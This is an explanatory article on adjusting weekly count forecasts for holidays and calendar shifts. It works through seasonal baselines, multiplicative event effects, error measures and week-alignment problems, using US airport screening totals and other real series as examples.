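# Holiday and calendar effects in forecasting weekly counts

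## What a weekly count forecast consists of

A weekly count is the number of times something happens in a week, such as a traveller passing a checkpoint, a patient visiting a clinic, a person claiming a benefit or a shop selling an item. Hospitals, airlines, shops and government offices forecast these counts because they have to set rosters and order stock before the week begins. They usually forecast one to about eight weeks ahead, and underlying demand seldom changes much over so short a span. Holidays and festivals cause more trouble because they push counts up or down for a week or two, and many of them fall in a different week each year.

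Forecasters usually handle calendar effects in two steps. They first make a baseline forecast from past counts alone, then decide whether to adjust it for the particular event. The adjustment sometimes improves the forecast and sometimes makes it worse, and the main question is how to tell which will happen.

In a release dated Tuesday 24 November 2026, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2026), which runs US airport checkpoints, projected that 17.6 million people would pass through them from that day to Monday 30 November, the week of Thanksgiving. The count came to roughly 17.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers* (2026), so the projection was about 1% too low. Any such forecast has to account for five things: the level of the count, its growth, the season, the effect of the holiday, and the noise that nobody can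 forecast.

### The five parts

The level is the ordinary size of the count. TSA screened about 906.7 million people in 2025, or 17.4 million a week, according to agency testimony to Congress cited in *TSA Checkpoint Travel Numbers* (Lancelotte, 2026). That average happens to be within about 2% of the Thanksgiving count, but it is about 3.3 million too high for the week that began on 27 January 2025, when TSA's published daily counts add up to 14.1 million.

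The gap between those weeks is mostly due to season, the pattern that repeats at the same time every year. By the week of 28 April 2025 the total had reached 17.2 million, 22% above late January. Season is awkward to model in weekly data because a year averages 52.18 weeks, according to the textbook section *Weekly, daily and sub-daily data*, and most standard methods need a whole number. One solution is to describe the season as a sum of smooth waves. In the textbook's example, a series of US petrol supply, the best-fitting model used 18 pairs of sine and cosine waves, or 36 coefficients for the season alone. These waves repeat on the same dates each year, so a holiday whose date moves needs its own term.

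Growth is the slow drift of the level, often expressed as a growth factor, the ratio of recent counts to those of the same weeks a year earlier. It is less steady than it looks. Good Judgment Open (2025), a site where members of the public post forecasts, gives 25,664,878 travellers for the ten days around Thanksgiving 2024 and 24,863,094 for the matching days of 2023, a rise of 3.2%. TSA (2024) had projected a rise of about 6% for a seven-day window within almost the same period. Growth nearly stopped in 2025, when the daily average rose from 2.47 to 2.48 million, according to FOX 13 News' *TSA sets all time record for daily screenings* (2025). Lancelotte's figures show the next year starting 1.5% ahead of 2025 and falling 0.7% behind it by 23 September.

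An event effect is the proportional change in a count that a holiday, festival or other dated event causes, compared with the same week without it. The effect on a weekly total can be much smaller than the effect on any one day. Memorial Day in 2025 fell on Monday 26 May. TSA screened 6% more people on the Friday before it than on the previous Friday, but 16% fewer on the Sunday than on the previous Sunday, because many travellers waited until Monday to fly home. The total for that Monday-to-Sunday week rose only 2%. Even the 2% is not the event effect alone, because early summer was already lifting the count, by 5.6% in the week before. Forecasters cannot observe the same week without its holiday, so they have to estimate what the count would have been, usually from a handful of earlier years.

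The rest of the count is noise, which the forecaster cannot predict. Noise can have real causes. On Sunday 29 November 2026, severe weather helped to delay 7,803 US flights and cancel 164, as Silverman reported in *Trump admin takes Thanksgiving travel victory lap after FAA outage* (2026). Sixteen days earlier, a telecommunications failure had stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. No one could have known the date of either event two months ahead.

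Official statisticians split their series in much the same way. *Review of Available Programs for Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Data* (Evans, Monsell and Sverchkov, 2021) covers programs for the weekly count of new US unemployment claims and presents one model as a sum of trend, seasonal, holiday, outlier and irregular parts. The trend covers level and growth together, and the irregular part is the noise. Outliers get a separate term so that unusual weeks, such as the first weeks of the pandemic, do not distort the other parts.

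### From the parts to a forecast

The simplest seasonal baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For weekly counts, this is last year's count for the comparator week, the past week that the forecaster takes as a starting point. A year-over-year baseline multiplies that count by a growth factor. Both baselines already include the level and the season, but they also carry over the effect of any event in the comparator week, and this is where adjustments go wrong most easily. If last year's week and this year's both contain Thanksgiving, the baseline already includes the holiday, and a forecaster who adds 3% for Thanksgiving counts it twice. If the holiday has moved to a different week, the baseline puts its effect in the wrong week.

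A model can make the event adjustment by rule, or a person can make it by hand. A person's change to a statistical forecast is called a judgemental adjustment. *Judgmental adjustments*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, lists holidays, promotions and large sporting events as typical reasons for one, and recommends adjusting only for important information that the model lacks. According to the textbook, large adjustments tend to help, while small ones, especially upward ones, tend to hurt, partly because people see patterns in noise and partly because changing a forecast makes it feel like their own.

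### Additive and multiplicative effects

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 boxes of sweets in an ordinary week and 1,200 in the week before a festival. The festival's effect could be additive (200 more boxes) or multiplicative (1.2 times ordinary sales), and that year's data fit both descriptions equally well. But if ordinary sales double to 2,000 boxes, an additive effect gives 2,200 for the week before the festival and a multiplicative effect gives 2,400.

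For most counts of people or sales the multiplicative form is the better first guess. If each customer becomes 20% more likely to buy, a shop with twice the customers gains twice as many extra sales. This is why forecasters usually state event effects as percentages and work with the logarithm of the count. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so that

log(count) = log(level) + log(growth) + log(season) + log(event) + noise

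and ordinary regression can estimate the terms. The festival adds log 1.2, or 0.182, whether the shop is small or large. Converting back with the exponential function also guarantees a forecast above zero, which an additive model does not.

Zero has no logarithm, so a series with empty weeks needs a model that takes the logarithm of the expected count instead of the observed counts. Also, the exponential of an average logarithm is a typical value (the median, if the noise is symmetric on the log scale), which is slightly below the mean. The gap is about 0.5% when the noise is 10% and close to 5% when it is 30%, which is enough to matter when adding up forecasts across many shops.

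The multiplicative form can also fail. New unemployment claims in the United States averaged under 400,000 a week before 2020 and passed 6 million in one week that spring. A holiday effect of 10% would have meant 40,000 claims before the pandemic and 600,000 at its peak, though nothing about the holiday had changed. Evans and colleagues note that the program the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for this series can now treat the effects as either multiplicative or additive.

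### How much a count varies by chance

Even if a forecaster knew the level, growth, season and event effect exactly, the count would still differ from the forecast. The usual starting point for estimating the size of this error is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. In this model the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is the square root of the mean. A clinic that expects 100 patients a week has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean, while a hospital network that expects 10,000 has one of 100, or 1%. Even with no change in demand, the clinic will see between 80 and 120 patients in about 19 weeks out of 20, so a festival that raises attendance by 5% will be undetectable there in any single year.

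For 17.8 million air travellers, the Poisson model gives a standard deviation of about 4,200 people, or 0.02%. TSA's Thanksgiving forecast missed by on the order of 200,000. Some of that is forecasting error, but the Poisson model also understates the variation because it assumes that travellers are independent. In fact, families book together, a cancelled flight removes all its passengers from the count, and weather and fares shift many people's plans in the same direction. Most real counts vary more than the Poisson model allows, which is called overdispersion.

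The negative binomial model makes room for it by letting the average rate itself wander from week to week. If the mean is μ, the variance becomes μ + αμ², where α measures the extra variation; α = 0 gives the Poisson model back. With α = 0.01, which corresponds to a rate that wanders by about 10%, the results are these:

| Mean count | Poisson standard deviation | Negative binomial standard deviation (α = 0.01) |
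|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 14 (14%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,005 (10%) |

Overdispersion barely changes the spread of the small count, but it removes nearly all the precision expected of the large one, because variation in the rate does not average out as the count grows. Suppose a series with a mean of 10,000 came in 3% high in last year's festival week. Under the Poisson model, that is three standard deviations above the mean and looks like a firm event effect to build into this year's forecast. With the overdispersion in the table, it is less than a third of one standard deviation, and a forecaster who adjusts for it is most likely copying last year's noise into this year's forecast.

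### Measuring the error

A forecaster needs a measure of error to tell whether an adjustment helped. Two ordinary weeks in spring 2026 provide an example. Kalshi is an exchange where people trade contracts on TSA's weekly average, and the contracts settle on the agency's own figures. These were 2,428,610 travellers a day in Kalshi's *TSA avg check-ins from Apr 27 to May 3, 2026* (2026) and 2,397,280 a day in Kalshi's *TSA avg check-ins from May 4 to 10, 2026* (2026). The table multiplies these averages by seven and compares the results with two baselines. The first is the seasonal naive forecast, which uses TSA's counts from 52 weeks earlier. The second multiplies those counts by 1.015, the growth that Lancelotte gives for the first quarter of 2026.

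| Week (thousands of travellers) | Count in 2026 | Count 52 weeks earlier | Miss, seasonal naive | Miss, with 1.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April–3 May | 17,000 | 17,235 | 235 | 493 |
| 4–10 May | 16,781 | 17,125 | 344 | 601 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their direction. It is about 290,000 travellers for the seasonal naive forecast and 547,000 for the version with growth. Multiplying by a growth factor nearly doubled the error here because growth had turned negative since the first quarter.

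An MAE in travellers cannot be compared with an MAE in patients. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) allows such comparisons by expressing each miss as a share of the actual count before averaging. The two baselines have MAPEs of 1.7% and 3.2%. For comparison, TSA's projections for three recent holiday periods (Independence Day and Thanksgiving in 2026, and the winter holidays before them) missed by 2.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%. MAPE is unreliable when counts are small. A forecast of four patients in a week when two came has an error of 100%, and in a week when none came MAPE is undefined.

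The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids both problems. It divides the MAE by the average miss of a seasonal naive forecast over past data, usually the model's training data. If the seasonal naive forecast had missed by an average of 400,000 travellers a week over the preceding years, the two baselines would have MASE scores of 0.72 and 1.37. A score below 1 means that the forecast missed by less, on average, than repeating last year's counts did over the past data. The seasonal naive forecast itself need not score exactly 1, because the test weeks may be easier or harder to forecast than the past weeks that set the scale.

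### Backtests

The seasonal naive forecast in the table was too high both times, by 1.4% and 2.1%. A growth factor of 0.983 would have brought both misses under 60,000, but nobody had that number in April. To avoid this kind of hindsight, a backtest tests a method by forecasting past periods using only the data available before them.

A fair test would make the forecast at the start of the second week, when the first week's count has just become available. That count was 0.986 times the count 52 weeks earlier. Multiplying the count from 52 weeks before the second week by this ratio gives a forecast of 16.89 million, which misses by 111,000, a third of the seasonal naive forecast's error. One week is too little evidence to judge growth factors in general. A proper backtest moves forward a week at a time, recalculates the forecast at each step, and averages the errors over many weeks.

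A backtest can overstate a method's accuracy if it uses data that was not available at the time of the forecast. Agencies revise their figures: FOX 13 News reported 3,133,924 travellers for the record day of 30 November 2025, and the figure is now 3,134,613. That revision is trivial, but in other series the first published count can be well below the final one, so a backtest on final figures makes the method look more accurate than it is. The same problem arises if the forecaster estimates the Thanksgiving effect from 2019 to 2025 and then uses it to "forecast" Thanksgiving 2023, because the estimate already includes the 2023 outcome. Even a test that avoids these problems has few cases for an annual event, since five years of weekly data contain about 260 weeks but only five Thanksgivings.

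## How to compare a week with the same week of last year

The year-over-year baseline is a single multiplication:

forecast = count in the comparator week × growth factor

Suppose a clinic saw 1,200 patients in last year's comparator week. Over the past four weeks it saw 4,620, against 4,400 in the same four weeks a year earlier, so the growth factor is 4,620 ÷ 4,400 = 1.05 and the forecast is 1,200 × 1.05 = 1,260. Weekly averages give the same result. Last year's comparator week was about 1.09 times as busy as last year's four-week average (1,200 ÷ 1,100), and multiplying this year's average of 1,155 by that ratio also gives 1,260. The baseline therefore combines last year's calendar pattern with this year's level.

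It is hard to decide which weeks count as the same. A 365-day year is 52 weeks and one day, so the weeks of two years never line up exactly, and holidays shift according to separate rules.

### Three kinds of holiday

Christmas, New Year's Day and US Independence Day fall on the same date every year, but their weekday moves forward by one day, or by two when a 29 February comes in between. A clinic that closes on Sundays and on Christmas Day loses a working day when Christmas falls on a Thursday but not when it falls on a Sunday. The weekday also affects which of the surrounding days are busiest. Christmas 2024 was a Wednesday, and the busiest day of that season at US airports was Friday 27 December. For 2025, with Christmas on a Thursday, TSA (2025) expected the peak on Sunday 28 December.

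Thanksgiving is the fourth Thursday of November, so its date varies from 22 to 28 November, but the long weekend always covers the same days of the week. Successive Thanksgivings are usually 52 weeks apart but sometimes 53, as they were between 23 November 2023 and 28 November 2024. Shops therefore had five fewer days between Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2024 than in 2023.

Other holidays follow the moon. Easter is the Sunday after the first full moon on or after 21 March, according to church tables, and falls between 22 March and 25 April. Eid follows a purely lunar calendar of 354 or 355 days, so it comes 10 to 12 days earlier each year and passes through all the seasons in about 33 years. Many countries confirm the date by sighting the new moon, so it can differ between them. In 2025, Eid al-Fitr began on Sunday 30 March in Saudi Arabia and on Monday 31 March in Pakistan. Lunar New Year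 and Diwali follow lunisolar calendars, which add a month every two or three years to stay in season. These festivals come about 11 days earlier each year for a year or two, then almost three weeks later the next year.

The table gives the dates with their ISO week numbers in brackets. ISO weeks run from Monday to Sunday, and week 1 contains the year's first Thursday.

| Holiday | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
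|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas Day | 25 December (52) | 25 December (52) | 25 December (51) |
| Thanksgiving | 27 November (48) | 26 November (48) | 25 November (47) |
| Easter Sunday | 20 April (16) | 5 April (14) | 28 March (12) |
| Eid al-Fitr (Saudi Arabia) | 30 March (13) | 20 March (12) | about 9 March (10) |
| Lunar New Year | 29 January (5) | 17 February (8) | 6 February (5) |
| Diwali | 20 October (43) | 8 November (45) | 29 October (43) |

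### Matching by date

The simplest comparison is with the same dates last year. This keeps the time of year and any fixed-date holiday the same but shifts every weekday by one. The travel site Johnny Jet warns against comparing single TSA dates for this reason, as 9 August was a Saturday in 2025 and a Sunday in 2026. Over a full seven days the shift matters little, because each period contains every weekday once. Over any other length it can distort the comparison considerably. AAA Northeast's *Air Travel Was Up in 2025, But Growth Slowed, Patterns Shifted* reports that airport screenings from 7 to 12 November 2025 were 6.21% below the same period of 2024. If the comparison is by date, as the wording suggests, the six days ran from Friday to Wednesday in 2025 and from Thursday to Tuesday in 2024, so 2025 has a Wednesday in place of a Thursday. In TSA's spring 2025 counts, Thursdays had about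 0.4 million more people than Wednesdays, which would account for nearly three of the 6.21 points.

Holidays can distort even a seven-day comparison. Johnny Jet reports 16.44 million screenings for 1 to 7 September 2026, 0.2% more than on the same dates in 2025. Labor Day, the first Monday of September, fell on the 1st in 2025 and on the 7th in 2026, so the 2026 dates included all four days of the long weekend and the 2025 dates only the last. Comparing weeks at the same point relative to Labor Day would probably show that travel fell.

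### Matching by week number

Most weekly reports match by week number. This usually means going back 364 days, which keeps the weekdays aligned and puts the earlier week one or two days off the same dates. Matching by week number fails after a year with 53 weeks. Evans, Fields and Scott (2006), in *Developing and Improving a Moving Regression Weekly Seasonal Adjustment Program*, calculate how often such years occur. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, or 20,871 weeks, which is 71 more than 400 years of 52 weeks. So 71 years in every 400 have a 53rd week, nearly always five or six years apart.

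ISO year 2026 has 53 weeks. Both its week 1 (29 December 2025 to 4 January 2026) and its week 53 (28 December 2026 to 3 January 2027) contain a New Year's Day. Week 1 of 2027 is therefore 4 to 10 January, an ordinary working week in most countries, but a forecaster who matches weeks by number compares it with the New Year week of 2026. In 2025, TSA screened 12.6 million people from Wednesday 1 to Sunday 5 January, and 10.1 million on the same five days of the following week. If the drop is similar in 2027, a forecast matched by week number would be about 25% too high.

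The error lasts through all of 2027, because every week has the same number as a week that began 53 weeks earlier, which is nearly a week too early in the season. Between late January and late April 2025 the airport count rose by about 1.5% a week, and in a similar spring the mismatch would make forecasts about 1.5% too low. Thanksgiving falls in week 47 of 2027 but in week 48 of 2026. In a 2006 paper, Evans and colleagues estimated that new US unemployment claims drop by 20% in Thanksgiving week. For a count that drops by that much, a forecast based on week 47 of 2026 would be 25% too high (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

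Counting back 364 days, or exactly 52 weeks, keeps the weekdays aligned. For 4 to 10 January 2027 it gives 5 to 11 January 2026, and for Thanksgiving week 2027 it gives Thanksgiving week 2026. Because 52 weeks is one or two days shorter than a year, the difference adds up over longer periods, and the right step back for five years is 261 weeks, not 260.

### Matching by distance from the holiday

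Going back 364 days does not match Easter week with Easter week. Easter week was week 16 in 2025 (14 to 20 April) and week 14 in 2026 (30 March to 5 April). This method therefore compares Easter week of 2026 with an ordinary week, and week 16 of 2026, an ordinary week, with Easter week of 2025.

A holiday often affects neighbouring weeks too. On Easter Sunday 2025, TSA screened 5.7% fewer people than on the Sunday before. On Easter Monday, which belongs to the next ISO week, it screened 8.5% more than on the Monday before, as travellers flew home. The total for week 16, which ended on Easter Sunday, was 17.26 million, close to the 17.32 million average of weeks 15 and 18, but week 17 reached 17.95 million, about 3.6% above that average. School breaks may explain some of the rise. In this series, a 2026 forecast based on the count 364 days earlier would be too low for the week after Easter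 and too high for week 17. If a count changes both in Easter week and in the week after, the forecast will be wrong for four weeks, two at last year's Easter dates and two at this year's.

The alternative is to match weeks by their distance from the holiday, so that Easter week is compared with Easter week and the week after with the week after. This lines up the holiday but misaligns the season, by two weeks in this example. For air travel in April that matters little, because the count is fairly flat. For flu consultations, which can fall quickly in spring, the two weeks could matter more than Easter does. The choice is easier for Thanksgiving, since its date never varies by more than six days.

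Monthly figures have the same problem. In the monthly counts published with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *October 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Up 1.6%*, passenger boardings on US airlines fell 0.8% from November 2023 to November 2024 and rose 5.8% from December 2023 to December 2024. The busy Sunday after Thanksgiving had moved from 26 November in 2023 to 1 December in 2024. Growth over the two months combined was 2.6%.

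### Joining the baseline and the event effect

If no comparator lines up both the event and the season, the forecaster can keep the season aligned and correct for the event. The formula follows from the parts of a count. Let L be the level (including growth), S the season, E the event effect on the log scale and e the noise. For the target week t and the comparator week c,

log(count in t) = log L(t) + log S(t) + E(t) + e(t)

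log(count in c) = log L(c) + log S(c) + E(c) + e(c)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only differences. The season terms nearly cancel if both weeks come from the same time of year. The growth factor g estimates L(t) ÷ L(c), and the best guess for the noise is zero. That gives

forecast = count in c × g × exp(E(t) − E(c))

Only the difference between the two event effects enters the forecast. Take the sweet shop again, with ordinary sales of 1,000 boxes last year, a festival effect of 20% (0.182 on the log scale) and growth of 5%:

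| Festival falls in | E(t) − E(c) | Correct forecast | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | 0 | 1,200 × 1.05 = 1,260 | Adding 20% anyway: 1,512, or 20% too high |
| Target week only | +0.182 | 1,000 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 1,260 | Adding nothing: 1,050, or 17% too low |
| Comparator week only | −0.182 | 1,200 × 1.05 ÷ 1.2 = 1,050 | Removing nothing: 1,260, or 20% too high |
| Neither week | 0 | 1,000 × 1.05 = 1,050 | |

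The first row counts the festival twice, because last year's 1,200 boxes already include its effect. This is an easy mistake to make when the forecaster knows that the festival raises sales by 20% and sees that it falls in the target week. If the forecaster has reason to expect a stronger festival this year, say one that raises sales by 25%, the right adjustment is 1.25 ÷ 1.2, an increase of about 4%.

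A festival that moves needs two corrections, one for the week it has moved to and one for the week it has left. Forecasters tend to forget the second, because that week looks ordinary on this year's calendar. If a festival raises a week's count by 20%, dividing by 1.2 removes the effect, so a count of 1,260 becomes 1,050. Subtracting 20% gives 1,008, which is 4% too low.

Evans and colleagues estimate that new unemployment claims are about 4.6% lower at Easter than otherwise. Suppose claims ran at 300,000 in an ordinary week last year and have grown 2% since. Easter falls in week 14 of 2026, so that week's uncorrected baseline of 306,000 is multiplied by 0.954, which gives about 292,000. Last year Easter fell in week 16, so the uncorrected baseline for week 16 of 2026 starts from a count of 286,200 and comes to about 292,000. Dividing by 0.954 brings it back to 306,000. Without the corrections,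 the forecast would be 4.8% too high for week 14 and 4.6% too low for week 16. These errors would almost cancel in a monthly total, so a monthly check would not reveal them.

Sometimes last year's week needs one holiday's effect removed and another's added. Week 13 of 2024 ended on Easter Sunday, and week 13 of 2025 ended on 30 March, the first day of Eid in Saudi Arabia and for many Muslims elsewhere. A grocer whose customers celebrate both holidays would have had to remove the effect of Easter from the 2024 count and add the effect of Eid.

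The effects in the formula have to be estimated from earlier years' data, usually by regression, and any error in an estimate carries over into the forecast. When the comparator is aligned, E(t) − E(c) is close to zero whatever the size of the effect, so the forecaster does not need to estimate it. This is a good reason to prefer an aligned comparator when the season allows one.

### The noise in a single comparator week

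The subtraction also left a noise term, e(t) − e(c). Nobody can forecast e(t), but e(c) is last year's noise, which the baseline carries into the forecast. If both have standard deviation σ and are independent, their difference has standard deviation √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. With weekly noise of 3%, the error is typically 4.2% even when the growth factor and the event effects are exact.

The growth factor adds its own noise because it compares k recent weeks with k weeks a year earlier, and with k = 1 it can be very unstable. Calculated Risk (2025), a blog on economic data, tracks the year-on-year change in the seven-day average of TSA screenings. The change was +2.6% on 23 March 2025, +1.3% on 16 April, −1.1% on 17 June and +0.5% on 27 July. Easter may explain part of the difference in the week ending 16 April, because it fell on 31 March in 2024 but had not yet occurred in 2025.

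Averaging over several years reduces the noise in the comparator. The ratio form of the baseline makes this simple. For each of the past n years, divide the comparator week's count by the average of the k weeks before the forecast. Then average the n ratios and multiply by this year's average for the same k weeks. With independent noise, the typical error of the forecast is

σ × √((1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/n))

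| Years averaged (n) | k = 1 week | k = 4 weeks | k = 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00σ | 1.58σ | 1.50σ |
| 3 | 1.63σ | 1.29σ | 1.22σ |
| 5 | 1.55σ | 1.22σ | 1.16σ |

Adding more years of data helps less after the third. With four growth weeks, using three years instead of one cuts the error by 18%, and using five cuts it by only another 5%.

A ratio averaged over several years partly reflects older habits. Suppose the true ratio drifts in one direction by 1 percentage point a year. Last year's ratio is then 1 point out of date, a three-year average is 2 points out and a five-year average is 3 points out. With weekly noise of 2% and four growth weeks, the total error is about 3.3% for one year, 3.3% for three years and 3.9% for five. Without drift, the errors would be 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.4%. Two or three years is a sensible choice when the forecaster does not know the drift. Older years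 also bring in disruptions such as the pandemic, and each added year needs its own alignment and event correction.

Longer growth windows involve a similar trade-off. An eight-week window is less noisy than a one-week window, but the formula treats noise as independent from week to week, while real demand also drifts slowly. If growth changed two weeks ago, most of an eight-week window is out of date.

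### Thanksgiving at US airports

Good Judgment asked forecasters how many travellers TSA would screen from 21 to 30 November 2025, the Friday before Thanksgiving to the Sunday after it. The right comparators are the ten-day periods in earlier years that also run from Friday to Sunday with Thanksgiving on the seventh day. TSA screened 24.86 million travellers in that period in 2023 and 25.66 million in 2024. Using the same calendar dates in 2024 would lower the comparator by roughly 1.5%, because it would replace the return Sunday, 1 December, when TSA screened 3.09 million travellers, with an ordinary Thursday.

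When the two weeks are aligned on the same events, the event effects cancel, so the forecast needs only a growth factor. Repeating the previous year's 3.2% growth would have given a forecast of 26.5 million. The outcome was between 25.6 and 26.2 million, which means growth was between −0.3% and +2.1%, so the previous year's rate was too old to use. Also adding a 3% uplift for Thanksgiving would have raised the forecast to 27.3 million, increasing the error.

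Growth can be measured from more recent weeks instead, but autumn 2025 was unusual because the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November. Many air traffic controllers stayed away from work, and on 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to cut flights. According to Travel Weekly's *The government shutdown put a damper on Thanksgiving air travel*, cancellation rates reached around 10% on 9 and 10 November, and the FAA lifted the limits on 17 November, ten days before Thanksgiving. According to AAA Northeast, screenings were up 3% in October and 2.2% over the whole shutdown, despite falling steeply from 7 November.

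Thanksgiving bookings also fell, from 1.6% ahead of the previous year on 31 October to 3.3% behind on 14 November, according to the aviation data firm Cirium. The Standard's *Thanksgiving air travel plans cut by US government shutdown* reported that they were 4.48% behind by 24 November. The next table applies each of these year-on-year changes to the 2024 count.

| Source of the growth factor | Growth | Forecast (millions) | In the right range? |
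|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving 2023 to 2024 | +3.2% | 26.5 | No, too high |
| October 2025 | +3.0% | 26.4 | No, too high |
| 1 October–12 November | +2.2% | 26.23 | No, too high by 0.03 |
| Bookings on 31 October | +1.6% | 26.1 | Yes |
| January–October 2025, per day | +0.7% | 25.8 | Yes |
| No growth (seasonal naive) | 0% | 25.7 | Yes |
| Bookings on 14 November | −3.3% | 24.8 | No, too low |
| Bookings on 24 November | −4.5% | 24.5 | No, too low |
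| 7–12 November | −6.2% | 24.1 | No, too low |

The January to October figure comes from subtracting November and December from AAA Northeast's annual totals and adjusting for the leap day in 2024. It doesn't show that the first half was weak and the autumn was strong.

Forecasting with growth from the weeks just before was slightly better than using last year's growth. Part of October's 3% growth comes from the calendar, because October 2025 had five Fridays and four Tuesdays, while October 2024 had four Fridays and five Tuesdays. A Friday has about half a million more travellers than a Tuesday, so this difference accounts for more than half a percentage point. The 2.2% growth for the longer period also needs a small correction, which puts its forecast almost on the boundary of the right range.

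The last days before the forecast were by far the worst guide, because they reflected the flight cuts and not the demand for travel two weeks later. Leaving out 7 to 12 November does not help either. Growth since 1 October is then about 3.6%, which gives a forecast of 26.6 million, but growth at Thanksgiving was at least 1.5 points lower. The gap probably reflects travellers who changed their plans during the shutdown, but it could also mean that flights in the peak week were already close to full and had less room to grow. One year of data is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

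The bookings gave too low an estimate of travel. The return Sunday, 30 November, was the busiest day in TSA's history. Cirium counted only domestic trips from 21 large airports for 26 to 30 November, a narrower group than the people TSA screens. Bookings also fell behind last year's pace partly because people waited to book, and The Standard reports that some airlines were planning for a surge of late bookings as confidence returned.

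The shutdown shows up more clearly in the monthly data. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *November 2025 U.S. Airline Traffic Data Down 2.9%* (2026) reports a 2.9% drop in boardings from November 2024, while TSA screenings fell by only 0.15%. The two series can differ because boardings cover only US airlines and count a connecting passenger once for each flight, so a forecaster should take the growth factor from the series being forecast. Both comparisons also make November 2025 look stronger than it was, because it included the Sunday after Thanksgiving, when many travelers return home. In 2024 that Sunday fell in December.

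Thanksgiving 2024 is a second test of scaling by recent growth. Airline boardings in October 2024 were 0.2% higher than a year before. Applying that growth to the 2023 count gives 24.9 million, which is 2.9% too low. The 6% growth in TSA's projection for that year would have given 26.4 million, 2.7% too high. Recent growth was too low in 2024 and too high in 2025, and two years are too few to show that it forecasts better than a factor of 1, which repeats last year's count.

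### The crowd and the agency

The 48 people who answered Good Judgment's question put 36% on the range from 25.0 to 25.6 million and 32% on the correct range above it. They gave 5% to the range that contains 26.5 million, so few of them carried last year's growth forward. Spreading each probability evenly over its range puts the crowd's median at about 25.4 million, a fall of about 1% from 2024. The crowd favoured the wrong range only narrowly, and the boundary at 25.6 million was almost exactly the 2024 count, so it was close to evenly split on whether travel would rise or fall slightly. News about bookings may explain the lean towards a fall.

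The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in a wrong answer. The crowd scores 0.63. Equal probabilities for all nine ranges would score 0.89, and putting all the probability on the range containing 26.5 million would score 2.

TSA's own projections are harder to judge because the agency keeps changing the window. TSA (2023) projected 30 million travellers over twelve days, and in 2024 it projected 18.3 million over seven. TSA (2025) expected more than 17.8 million over the eight days from 25 November to 2 December. According to Passport News' *All-Time Record*, the first seven of those days brought about 18 million. The eighth was a Tuesday, and an average Tuesday in 2025 had 2.16 million travellers, so the projection was about 12% too low for the full eight days. If the release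 should have ended the window on 1 December, it was only about 1% too low. Anyone who uses a published holiday total as a comparator has to check its dates first. Reports of the 2026 projection already disagree on them. Newsroom America's *TSA Braces for 17.6 Million Thanksgiving Travelers, Warns of Record Sunday* (2026) gives the window as 24 to 30 November, while Mion (2026), in *TSA anticipates nearly 18 million air travelers during Thanksgiving week*, ends it on the 29th, which leaves out a day with well over 2 million travellers.

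For 2026, the matching week is 25 November to 1 December 2025, which had about 18 million travellers. By Lancelotte's figures, screenings through 23 September were 0.7% below 2025, which gives a year-over-year baseline of 17.9 million. The actual count was 17.8 million, closer to the baseline than to the agency's projection of 17.6 million, though all three numbers are rounded and the 2025 total is approximate. The baseline's accuracy again depended on the growth factor, since the first quarter's 1.5% growth would have given 18.3 million. The 2026 total was about 1% below the previous year's, although the headline called it a record.

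The busiest day was harder to forecast than the week. Newsroom America lists 3,134,613 travellers for the Sunday after Thanksgiving in 2025 and 3,043,874 for the one in 2026, a fall of 2.9%. Applying the same 0.7% decline to the 2025 Sunday gives 3.11 million, 2.3% too high. The 2025 Sunday was the busiest day TSA had ever recorded, and a record is more likely than other days to be partly due to chance.

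## How much holidays and festivals change real counts

A holiday can change a weekly count by changing what people do or how the count is recorded. People may do more or less of something, as when commuters stay at home, or do it on a different day. The office that records the count may also close, or its reports may arrive late. These closures and delays do not change the underlying activity, but they cause some of the largest holiday effects in published data.

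### Road traffic

Cools, Moons and Wets (2007), in *Investigating the Effect of Holidays on Daily Traffic Counts*, analysed daily sensor counts from 2003 to 2005 for Brussels-bound traffic on the E314 motorway near Leuven. They regressed the count on the day of the week and a holiday marker, allowing the errors of neighbouring days to be correlated. Holidays reduced the count by 4,130 vehicles (standard error 304), or about 12% of the ordinary level of about 35,000 a day.

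Their definition of a holiday included public holidays, school vacations, the construction industry's three-week summer break, and the weekends next to any of these. The 12% is therefore an average over days when nearly everyone is off work and days when only some people are. By these estimates, a holiday Thursday still has about 7,000 more vehicles than an ordinary Sunday, which is plausible for a Thursday in the construction break but probably too many for Ascension Day.

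The effect on a weekly total depends on how many days the holiday affects. All seven days of a week in the Christmas vacation count as holidays, so the weekly total falls by about 12%, the same as the daily count. Ascension Day is always a Thursday, and the model treats the Friday and weekend after it as holidays too. Losing 4,130 vehicles on each of those four days lowers the weekly total by about 16,500, or just under 7% of a normal week. Whit Monday lowers its own week's total by only 1.7%, but the previous week's by 3.4%, because that week contains the adjoining weekend.

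Holidays also affect the days around them. *Inferring mobility reductions from COVID-19 disease spread along the urban-rural gradient* (2026) reports that in Germany, a public holiday on a working day reduces the time people spend away from home on neighbouring days too, because many take extra leave. The number of days affected is often a guess. In *Identifying the effect of public holidays on daily demand for gas*, Heaps, Farrow and Wilson (2018) report that engineers at a gas network in northern England expected holidays to change demand for one or two days on either side. The statisticians' model instead estimates the number of days from the data.

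A short school closure had an effect similar in size to the Belgian one. In *A City-Scale Dataset of Traffic Flows, Travel Times, and Urban Context* (2026), sensors near schools in one city recorded about 10% less traffic from 16 to 18 February than on the same weekdays of the weeks before and after. The largest drops came at about 8 am and 1 pm, when parents normally drive to and from school. This is only one closure, and its effect on the whole city was probably smaller because the researchers chose sensors close to schools.

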